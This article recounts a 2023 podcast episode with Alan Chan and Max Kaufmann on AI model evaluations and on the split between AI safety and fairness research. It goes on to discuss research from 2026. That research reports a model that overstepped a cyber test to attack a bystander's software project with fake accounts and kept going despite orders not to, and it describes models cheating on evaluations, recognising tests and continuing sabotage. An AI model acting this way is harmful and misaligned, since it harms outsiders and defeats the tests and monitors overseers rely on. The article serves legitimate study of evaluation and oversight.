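# Alan Chan and Max Kaufmann on The Inside View (May 2023): model evaluations, AGI timelines and coordination

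## The episode and its two guests

On 6 May 2023 Michaël Trazzi published a 73-minute conversation with two AI safety researchers, Alan Chan and Max Kaufmann, on his podcast *The Inside View*. The episode is titled "Alan Chan And Max Kauffman on Model Evaluations, Coordination and AI Safety" in the podcast feed, with Kaufmann's name misspelled. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and model evaluations are structured tests of what such systems can do or tend to do. Trazzi warned listeners that the discussion was much more casual than his usual interviews and "completely impromptu". He knew that both guests were interested in evaluations and thought it would be interesting to have them discuss the subject together.

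This account of the conversation is based on the timestamped outline that Trazzi published with it. The 41 headings are his own summaries, and they don't indicate who made which point except near the end, where Chan's name appears.

The podcast's name comes from forecasting. An inside view is a prediction based on the details of the problem at hand, while an outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. Trazzi gives this definition in *About* and explains that he wanted a place where people could discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The three interviews he released in January 2023 ran from just under two hours to two and three quarters, according to his episode list for *The Inside View*. After a gap of more than three months, he released five episodes in eleven days,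 and the one with Chan and Kaufmann was the fourth. Two days earlier, when introducing the computer scientist Breandan Considine, he had written that he sometimes invites guests who disagree about existential risk so that people in AI will talk to each other more and coordinate better. Chan and Kaufmann, by contrast, both already worked on AI safety.

### The guests in May 2023

Chan was a PhD student at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal, advised by Nicolas Le Roux. He had recently been working with David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge whose group studied alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. According to Trazzi's notes in *The Inside View*, Krueger was also interested in governance and global coordination. Chan was also a visiting researcher at Cambridge for part of his time as a student, and the Bennett School there lists his focus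 as the sociotechnical aspects of AI safety, meaning how people and institutions affect the technical problem.

Trazzi already knew Chan as a collaborator. Chan had interviewed Christoph Schuhmann for the podcast at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. Schuhmann co-founded LAION, the non-profit that released an open dataset of 5.85 billion images with matching text. The interview was part of a series in which attendees could try to change the interviewer's mind about the claim that existential risk from AI is greater than 10%. Judging by the outline, Schuhmann held that regulating generative models would achieve nothing, and existential risk came up only in the last two of the interview's 32 minutes. Trazzi released the interview on 1 May 2023 and introduced Chan in it as a friend of the podcast.

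Chan was also a guest on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) at the same conference. According to the notes for MLST's *ALAN CHAN* (2022), he was a student working on how to measure harms from language models (AI models that learn from large amounts of text and produce more of it) and on the incentives that AI agents have to affect the world. His earlier projects included the regulation of explainability in algorithms and the effects of global exclusion in AI development. Roughly half of these topics fit the work of fairness researchers and the other half that of AI safety researchers, which may be part of why the distance between the two groups took up so much of the conversation with Kaufmann.

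Nearly nine minutes of the episode are about how Chan got into the field. In his headings for this part, Trazzi mentions a desire to reduce suffering and improve lives, then a range of interests and a concern for global problems. Chan finally turned to AI safety because he realised that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, could be dangerous.

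Kaufmann was research assistant to Owain Evans, an alignment researcher. MATS's *Owain Evans* lists among Evans's earlier work TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Trazzi described Kaufmann as spending most of his time thinking about and fixing problems that might arise as developers scale up current machine-learning systems. Kaufmann was also interested in failures that involve several AI systems at once, and in situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

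### Why evaluations were a live subject

An evaluation, or eval, can test a model's ability or its inclination. A researcher might test ability by giving the model a broken program to fix. To test inclination, the researcher might set a task in which cheating would raise the model's score, and see whether it cheats.

Most of the models in question were foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and the developer or its customers then adapt to many uses. One model can end up in a tutoring app, a programming tool and a company's customer service. This makes it harder to test than a product with a single purpose, because testers have to guess what people will later connect it to and ask of it.

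By the spring of 2023 these models were changing fast. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. At the end of April, Trazzi published an interview from the previous October, with a note that much of it referred to what people knew when they recorded it, before newer developments such as AutoGPT. AutoGPT is a program that has a language model plan and carry out the steps toward a broad goal by itself, so finding out what a model could do now meant looking at its actions as well as its answers.

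Developers had also begun to test their models for safety before releasing them. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, September 2023) treats this as settled practice and cites OpenAI.

Beth Barnes, who led work on evaluations at the Alignment Research Center, argued in a 2023 talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, that good tests could lower existential risk. If a developer releases a model that turns out to be catastrophic, the developer probably either thought wrongly that the model was safe, or knew it was risky but expected somebody else to do something dangerous anyway, or some of each. A test that can detect whether a model is an existential risk would correct the mistaken belief. It can also relieve the pressure from rivals, provided that it is concrete enough for developers to agree in advance on the precautions they will all take if a model reaches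 a given result. A developer who trusts the agreement has less reason to rush. The case for evaluations was therefore partly about coordination from the start, and the two subjects in the episode's title are more closely related than they might seem. The argument does rest on the large assumption that the tests can reliably detect the risk.

AGI is hard to forecast while its definition stays loose. Trazzi's next episode, a four-minute explainer released three days later, covered the researcher Richard Ngo's proposal for a more precise definition. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t for the task. That time is a minute for a one-minute AGI and a month for a one-month AGI.

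The other is FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. People in AI safety also use the name for the researchers around the conference, who study the harms algorithms cause today. A typical subject would be software that screens job applicants and marks down women.

### The running order

Grouped by subject, Trazzi's headings come to twelve stretches.

| Start | Subject | Length |
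|---|---|---|
| 0:00:00 | Introduction | 1 min 16 s |
| 0:01:16 | What evaluations should test, and what passing them means | 9 min 44 s |
| 0:11:00 | Whom evaluations must convince; AI safety and FAccT | 16 min 27 s |
| 0:27:27 | Evaluations as one safeguard among several | 1 min 36 s |
| 0:29:03 | How alignment might come to be solved in 2040 | 4 min 1 s |
| 0:33:04 | AGI timelines, and which abilities matter | 4 min 11 s |
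| 0:37:15 | Alignment as a public good; coordination; "dignity" | 5 min 13 s |
| 0:42:28 | Society after superintelligence | 5 min 14 s |
| 0:47:42 | Frustrations with the AI safety community; building bridges | 8 min 20 s |
| 0:56:02 | Strange goals, suffering and cooperation | 5 min 52 s |
| 1:01:54 | Chan's path into AI safety | 8 min 45 s |
| 1:10:39 | Chan's current work | 2 to 3 min |

The conversation opened with how language models would turn into the AI systems of the future, a question Trazzi calls "confusing". The first point about method, at 3:23, was that evaluations should measure what a model does instead of asking it yes-or-no questions. The speakers spent about the next three minutes on how to find the situations in which dangerous behaviour would appear, so that somebody could write concrete tests for them. A heading at 7:29 refers to an implicit optimisation process that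 affects evals and benchmarks. Presumably the idea was that developers who watch a score tend to keep whatever raises it, even if nobody trains on the test directly. By 8:45 the three had reached the main limit of evaluations, which is that a model can pass them and still be unsafe.

At 11:00 the discussion turned to who would believe the results of evaluations, which have to convince people if they are to influence how companies develop AI. According to Trazzi's heading a minute later, they might convince the AI safety community but not people in FAccT. Much of the next quarter of an hour was about why AI risk is hard to explain to other communities and why many people do not care about it. Longtermism, the view that what happens to people in the far future matters a great deal to what we should do now, came up as one obstacle because it puts off some people who would otherwise listen. At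 21:50 the discussion moved to whether AI safety is a case of Pascal's mugging, an argument that uses a tiny chance of an enormous loss to justify almost any demand. The answer seems to have come at 23:15, in the longest segment of this stretch: anyone who believes that companies will deploy large foundation models already has enough reason to start worrying.

The middle of the episode moved quickly. It spent a minute and a half on how AI generalises to new situations, how to specify what AI should aim for, and evaluations as one more layer of security in a portfolio of approaches. Next was a thought experiment in which alignment is solved in 2040 and the task is to explain what made it happen. Timelines, the field's word for forecasts of when AGI or some other level of AI will arrive, got a little over two minutes, under a heading that describes them as uncertain and "anchored by vibes".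 Two more minutes went to agency, strategic awareness and planning as the abilities that matter.

Coordination appears in only one heading, at 37:15, where Trazzi pairs it with the idea that alignment is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. The next item, on dignity as a useful heuristic in the face of doom, is timestamped 0:06:48, which must be a slip because it falls between items at 37 and 42 minutes. The phrase probably echoes *Death with Dignity*, an essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that Trazzi discussed with another guest that July. About five minutes of discussion followed, until 47:42, on what society would look like with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

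The conversation then returned to the two research communities. Trazzi had evidently asked about the biggest frustration with the AI safety community, and the reply was the lack of bridge-building towards fairness researchers. The suggested remedy was to attend the other side's conferences and try to understand their views. The next subject was AI systems with odd instrumental goals (goals adopted as a means to some further end) and the suffering that such systems could magnify if they controlled resources. A minute and a half followed on cooperation as the way to reach outcomes that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. That sounds close to Kaufmann's interest in failures among several AI systems, though it could as easily have been about people. The last eleven minutes are about Chan, and the outline has no matching part on Kaufmann.

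These lengths don't quite match the title. The items on evaluations total between eleven and twelve minutes. Nearly twenty-four minutes, about a third of the episode, went to the divide between AI safety researchers and people who do not share their worry, especially those at FAccT. Coordination between companies or countries may have come up at 37:15, but no heading mentions governments or treaties. The closest is the heading at 9:41, for an item of just over a minute on balancing technical evaluations with social governance. Judging by the outline, the coordination that the guests discussed at length was the kind that two groups of researchers need to work on the same problem.

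### What the guests did next

By September 2023 Kaufmann was at the UK Foundation Model Taskforce, a government body on AI safety. Berglund and colleagues' paper on situational awareness lists him with that affiliation. He was one of its five equal first authors, and Evans was the senior author. The same month, Kaufmann, Evans and five others published *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* (2023), which reports a surprising failure of language models to generalise from a fact to the same fact in reverse.

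Chan finished his doctorate at Mila. MATS's *Alan Chan* lists Krueger as his second adviser alongside Le Roux, so the collaboration that Trazzi mentioned in 2023 had become formal. He is now a Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation. There he mainly studies how to govern AI agents, systems that pursue goals with limited supervision. His publications on GovAI's *Alan Chan* range from identifiers for AI systems to the surge in demand that agents could create for government services.

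Chan and Kaufmann also wrote a paper together, with Krueger among their ten co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes ways to track AI agents and was presented at FAccT in Rio de Janeiro thirteen months after the episode.

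## What evaluations show about a model, and what they miss

The episode's first point about method is that evaluations should test a model's actions, not its answers. A question about conduct mainly tests whether the model knows the approved answer, and a model that has learned from a large share of the internet usually does. Testing actions takes more work, however, because a tester can put hundreds of questions to a model and have a program score the answers. *Updates on AISI's work*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called this question-based method common in 2024.

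### Asking a model and watching it

AISI, which grew out of the taskforce that Kaufmann joined in 2023, came across an unusually clear case in July 2026 while testing the hacking skill of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for acceptance. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm came of it.

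Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to sixteen statements suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm anybody and whether the rules allowed this.

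After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behavior didn't change. With all sixteen edits in place, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly ordering it not to attack, it still continued in three runs out of 25. A tester who had only asked the model would have concluded that it understood the limits of the exercise and would keep to them.

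Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed the same gap between their answers and their actions. The sixth, Anthropic's later Opus 5.5, did not attack at all. The gap also depended on the question's wording. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their answers. These results support the episode's claim, and the sensitivity to wording is another reason to distrust a test made only of questions.

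The questions were still useful, because the attacks alone could have come from a model that couldn't tell a real person from a character in the exercise. The answers make that explanation much weaker and suggest that the models had this knowledge but didn't act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and found that, depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was part of the simulation on grounds that proved nothing, such as a file in the project showing that its owner used an AI coding assistant.

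They tentatively suggest that Anthropic's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not it was sound. They could not check either idea without details of the training. Both ideas fit the episode's brief item on how AI generalises and how to specify its goals.

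### Finding the situations that matter

Observing a model's actions helps only if the tester chooses the right situation to observe. An instruction such as "test whether the model is harmful" is too general to run. Someone has to decide what the task is, which tools the model has, and what goes wrong during the task.

The July incident shows how hard this is to do in advance. AISI came across the attack on a bystander while running a routine test of skill. Until then, the institute lacked a description precise enough to test: a model that has a hard task, has a record of failed attempts, and can reach outsiders who might be useful. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated scenarios of this kind and followed each model through five stages, from looking into an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code.

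| Model | Runs | Runs that reached attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
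| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 (an OpenAI model, like the others with GPT in their names) have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up, reasoning that the attack looked too difficult. An easier scenario or a more capable successor could produce a different score. The score for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because about three quarters of its runs hit a length limit before they were due to end.

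Small changes in a test's starting point can also change its result. When UK AISI tested in April 2026 whether models would sabotage AI safety research, neither of two new Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did so spontaneously. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it at roughly twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6. A test of spontaneous sabotage alone would have missed this difference. UK AISI also found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes the ability that a test measures, so a low score under a tight cap doesn't establish that the model can't do the task.

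### When the score becomes the target

Once a good test exists, developers look at its results, which is enough to start the implicit optimisation discussed in the episode.

An illustration, which isn't the guests' own, gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model that are all equally safe. It scores each on a safety test whose random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, and releases the version with the highest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 20 lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above zero. The winner's score therefore overstates its safety by

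1.87 × 5 ≈ 9 points.

Choosing between two versions would give an overstatement of just under 3 points, and choosing among 100 about 12.5.

Real versions differ in safety, which makes the problem smaller. If their true safety also varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner scores about 13 points above the average. Picking the best scorer is then still sensible, but the developer will overestimate the improvement, because about half of that lead is luck. It can correct the error simply by testing the winner again with fresh trials and publishing the second score.

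Repeating a test will not reveal that a model has learned it too narrowly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on Anthropic's older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. The researchers also trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task from the one tested, and its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. A developer with only the test score could easily have concluded that the first kind of training had improved the model's conduct in general. The audits revealed the problem because nobody had trained towards them.

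The model being tested can also cheat to raise its score. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, so people may be too alarmed about its abilities. But the cheating is also real evidence about the model's inclinations.

### What a pass leaves open

That a pass doesn't guarantee safety is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take a second illustration, again not from the episode, in which a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

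(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003.

So the clean record is compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 0.3%. At 0.3%, the model would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar uses, and popular models get far more uses than that.

In the table above, the 300 clean runs of Opus 5.5 give an upper bound of about 1%. This is generous to the model, because the runs were three repetitions of each of 100 scenarios. If the repetitions added nothing new, the bound would be closer to 3%.

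The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Users will bring situations that no tester thought of, which is the problem of contexts again, and more trials of the same scenarios won't reveal how the model behaves in those situations. A worse possibility is that the model behaves differently because it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

This recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is a special case of situational awareness. In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, a later interview with Trazzi, Evans warns that a model with harmful goals could behave well in every evaluation and act on its goals only once deployed, when oversight is weaker. To do that, the model would have to distinguish evaluation from deployment.

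Kaufmann worked on one part of this a few months after the episode. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues asked whether a model can use what it has read about a test when the test doesn't repeat that information. This matters in practice because descriptions of safety tests are public and end up in training data. The researchers trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, was described as answering in German, but the training data contained no examples of it doing so. They then prompted the model in English to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German, and checked the language of the reply.

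The models could do it, to the researchers' surprise, but only when the training data restated each description in many different wordings. Larger models did better in both OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA-1 family. One of the abilities needed for deception already existed in weak form and improved with scale, but the experiment did not show a model deceiving anyone, or even recognising a test by itself.

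Evans's group later built a benchmark of about 17 tasks and 12,000 questions and ran it on 19 models. In one task, models have to tell apart prompts from different stages of a model's development, such as training and capability testing. In another, Claude 3 Opus guessed that it might be taking part in a study of self-awareness, although it was not told this in any question.

Measurements from 2026 are less reassuring. While Mythos 5 worked through the simulated scenarios, its written reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues afterwards asked it an open question about the purpose of the exercise, 45% of its answers identified alignment testing as at least part of it. The share of runs in which this suspicion affected its behaviour probably lies between the two, because a model may not write down everything that affects it, and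 asking about a purpose invites it to think of one. Even so, counting only spontaneous remarks can miss many runs in which a model suspects a test.

Researchers can also look inside the model. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. At the best layer of each model, it ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models act on it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measure both how reliably models spot evaluations and how easy each evaluation is to spot, so that testers can find out which of their tests models recognize.

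Comparing older and newer models is harder when models can recognise tests. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the alignment test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

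Awareness can also distort results in the opposite direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will then exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% in the table is hard to interpret.

### Evaluations as one layer

The episode presents evaluations as one of several layers of security, an idea familiar from other safety work. If a test misses one dangerous model in ten and a monitoring system independently misses one in ten, together they miss one in a hundred.

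That figure assumes independence, and the incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt it. Some monitors read a model's reasoning. In a separate incident, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's unsound reasoning made its actions look legitimate. That reasoning also makes test results harder to interpret. A barrier that does not depend on what the model writes, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet, fails for different reasons and so adds more protection. Anthropic notes that AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

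Other layers lie outside the model and its developer altogether, in what Trazzi's outline calls social governance. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues start from the observation that nobody can govern AI agents well without knowing where, why, how and by whom they are used. They assess three kinds of measure:

- Agent identifiers tell the people and services dealing with an agent that it is an AI, and possibly which system it is and who is responsible for it.
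- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that somebody can step in.
- Activity logs record what an agent received and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident later.

In an interview, AXRP's *38.1* (2024), Chan compares such measures to road lines, street lights and licence plates, which help traffic run smoothly whoever is driving. These measures add to testing because they still work after it ends and in places it didn't cover, as a licence plate does on roads outside the driving test. Testers could also learn from records of real use which contexts they should write evaluations for.

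An agent that manages someone's email, money or medical appointments leaves a log that is a detailed record of that person's life, and the versions of each measure that reveal most about the agent also tend to reveal most about its user. Chan and colleagues discuss this loss of privacy and the concentration of power in the companies that hold the information. A large company that hosts agents can log all of them, but people who run an agent on their own hardware can leave out the logging, in which case the burden shifts to the firms that supply computing or online services. Similarly, in the July incident, an identifier would have warned the maintainer only if the hosting site had required one, since the model was making up accounts as it went.

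### False comfort and failed tests

These gaps raise the question of whether evaluations do more harm than good. Barnes argued for them on the grounds that a good test corrects a developer's mistaken belief that its model is safe. A poor test could instead strengthen that belief and give the developer apparent proof of safety to show others.

The best reply is that a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. One genuine failure establishes that the behaviour can happen, while a model that passes a thousand trials could still fail thousands of times in use. The July run gave AISI a specific behaviour to look for, and the institute then found attempts at it in six of the eight models it tested. The run also led AISI to tighten its own security. If it reached the right people, such a result might even serve as what Chan calls a warning shot, which alerts policymakers that they must coordinate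 at once.

Sceptics can answer that a failure in a simulation is also ambiguous, for the reason GPT-6 Astra illustrates. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such failures as important evidence. Mythos 5 declared real people to be simulated and attacked them, so a model's statement that nothing is real is weak evidence that it would behave better in a real situation. Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones in ordinary work, and OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Their recommendation to treat simulated failures as important evidence seems right for most of the models in the table, but less secure for one that correctly calls its surroundings fake in nearly nine runs out of ten.

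The reply justifies running imperfect tests, but people can still read too much into a pass, and testers have to address that in how they report their results. Reporting only that a model passed invites false comfort. If testers also gave the number of runs, the range of scenarios and how often the model recognised the test, readers could judge how much the pass shows. UK AISI did something like this in its sabotage tests. It called the absence of spontaneous sabotage encouraging, but added that it had tested a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being watched.

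## Whom evaluation results have to convince

Even a carefully reported result changes nothing until somebody with power over the model acts on it. Testers outside the company can rarely stop a release themselves, so they need a manager or a regulator who believes the test, sees the result as dangerous and knows what to do about it. Discussion of this problem begins eleven minutes into the episode.

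### From a result to a decision

Chan had already built his research around this step. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, he says he wants his evaluations to produce warning shots and threshold metrics. The warning shots are meant to alert policymakers that they must coordinate on AGI immediately. For the threshold metrics, the main parties would ideally agree not to deploy any model that scores above a certain level, such as "X amount of non-myopia", where non-myopia is a tendency to act for the sake of later consequences. Chan saw no solution to alignment coming, so it seemed most feasible to him to convince people that models are dangerous and alignment is hard. They could then decide together not to build or deploy certain systems until somebody had established whether alignment is solvable.

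Warning shots and thresholds require persuasion at different times. When a warning shot occurs, a company already has a model and money at stake in releasing it. The parties can argue about a threshold before anyone knows whose model will cross it, but they have to agree about a danger they haven't seen yet. The precautions Barnes proposed in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* work like a threshold.

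Richard Ngo, who proposed the t-AGI definition, worries that people work on safety evaluations mainly because something must be done and evaluations are something. He judges an idea for an evaluation by four criteria, and often sees proposals that fail all of them:

- Researchers can measure the thing rigorously. Simple tests are best, because every arbitrary choice gives the designer another chance to get the result they wanted.
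- The test gives a signal across scales. A pass-or-fail line is informative only around the time when models cross it.
- The ability is clearly worrying. Hacking and deception qualify, but he thinks automated AI research worries only people who already believe in existential risk.
- The result would motivate a useful response. If nobody knows what the response should be, working that out is often more valuable than writing the test.

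Chan's threshold metric does well on the last criterion because the agreement includes the response. It does less well at providing a signal across scales, unless testers also publish scores below the threshold. Non-myopia is a poor choice for persuading outsiders, since a program that plans ahead sounds useful to most people.

Ngo also expects product releases, demonstrations and warning shots to move people more than evaluations do. He evidently means real incidents by "warning shots", whereas Chan means test results. If Ngo is right, test results will work best as warning shots when they resemble a demonstration anybody can follow. Ngo's criterion about worrying abilities may be too strict, though. Many people dismiss existential risk because it sounds like science fiction, and it would sound less like science fiction if people could see AI doing AI research.

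A harsher critic, who shares the fear of extinction, argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that the safety community's flagship project ended up helping AI companies. A commenter under the essay replied that anybody who wants regulation has to convince decision-makers, and compared AI with medicines before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) existed, when people could sell whatever they wanted. The FDA put the burden of proof on the seller. Somebody would still have to win the argument for a similar rule for AI, but once it was in place, developers would have to persuade a regulator that a model is safe, and testers would no longer have to persuade everybody else that it is dangerous.

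### Why FAccT researchers might not be convinced

Fairness researchers are an important audience because they have studied harmful algorithms for years. If they reject a result, a policymaker has a defensible reason to ignore it.

Trazzi's headings suggest several reasons for the divide. One mentions "the association" between Silicon Valley and people in FAccT, which is ambiguous but presumably refers to distrust of the industry. According to others, a person's timelines and understanding of reinforcement learning (training by reward) may affect how they see existential risk, and talk of longtermism and agentic models gets in the way. Another suggests that the focus on immediate harms might be a rejection of speculative claims.

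Some leading fairness researchers had explained their position five weeks before the episode. FLI's March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, responded on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Their reply is on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

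DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms from automated systems are "real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy them, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The statement agrees with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, it objects that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and drew attention to imagined digital minds. It also says that such a letter is unsurprising from FLI, which it calls a longtermist organisation and associates with a future of enhanced posthumans and trillions of digital people. Some critics go further and claim that longtermism has historical roots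 in eugenics, as Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that week.

Money added to the distrust. PC Gamer reports that the Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million, and Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI. The Conversation's *Let’s base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* complains that Silicon Valley's fears lead to investment instead of caution, while most large technology firms have cut their responsible-AI teams. Chan's statement is on FLI's website, so a FAccT researcher might have been wary of his evaluations before seeing any results.

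The fairness researchers make one claim about responsibility and another about attention. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the second the distraction argument, which holds that concern about unlikely, extreme risks takes talent and funding away from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised groups. The safety side can reply that some measures help with both. Transparency rules of the kind DAIR wants would also help people who test for dangerous abilities. The complaint has more force when applied to research money, which is harder to share.

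The safety side can also argue that its case doesn't depend on people in the far future. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Barnes described the stakes as something like a 1% chance of an AI takeover, and said they were very high even for somebody who cares only about people alive now. She expected most of the world to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth a risk of that size to civilisation.

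### Is AI safety a Pascal's mugging?

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in a 2007 blog post, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a dialogue in 2009. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, continues the story after Pascal has given his wallet to a stranger who claimed magical powers and promised him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. Suppose, for illustration, that Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the stranger is honest. His expected gain is then

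10^18 days × 10^−16 = 100 days,

which is easily worth a wallet. If Pascal were more sceptical, the stranger could simply promise more. An argument of this form can therefore justify almost any demand, which is why the comparison is an insult.

For the charge to hold against AI safety, the probability of catastrophe has to be tiny. The probability of AGI does not settle this. Leaving aside catastrophes that don't involve AGI,

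P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe, given AGI).

Chan puts the chance of AGI before 2035 above 30%. If AGI had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk at 30% would be three in ten million, and the charge would look fair. If that chance were one in ten, the combined risk would be 3%, which no airline passenger would accept. Chan doesn't give a number for the chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe, but he gives reasons to think it isn't tiny: a misaligned system of superior intelligence would probably outcompete people, alignment seems unlikely to happen by default, and even aligned AGIs could come into conflict.

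A mugging also needs an enormous prize to make up for the tiny probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths without counting anyone in the future. At one in a billion, the figure would be eight, and the risk would look urgent only if someone added vast future populations. The objection to longtermism and the charge of mugging therefore both have force if the risk is minute, but lose most of it at 1%.

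Sceptics can reply that the 1% is invented. There are no past AGIs from which to calculate a frequency, and Ngo regards forecasts of AI risk as basically guesses that people should not present as objective. This is a good objection, but it turns the charge into an ordinary dispute about evidence, whereas Pascal's problem is that the argument persuades him even though he is almost sure the stranger is lying.

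In Russell's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates. An AI sceptic could do the same. If she puts the risk at one in a million but sees a 10% chance that people who put it at 10% are right, she should act on a risk of about 1%. But she needs some evidence for taking those people seriously, because otherwise any mugger could use the same calculation.

Stopping AI development for years would need a stronger case than paying for tests, because it would cost much more. Tests are cheap, and their results are useful even to people who doubt the risk.

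The answer in the episode was that the deployment of large foundation models is reason enough to worry. Companies were already deploying them in 2023, so hardly anyone could dispute the premise. But this doesn't answer the charge, because it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. It is a better argument for taking harm from these models seriously in general, which fairness researchers already do.

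### Chan's own attempt at a bridge

Five weeks after the episode, FAccT met in Chicago, where the programme included a paper that Chan had written with 21 others, Krueger among them. They thank Kaufmann for his comments. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, start from the fairness researchers' own view that people should anticipate harms before they happen, and apply it to systems with increasing agency. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with four marks:

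- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal when nobody has specified how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions far ahead.

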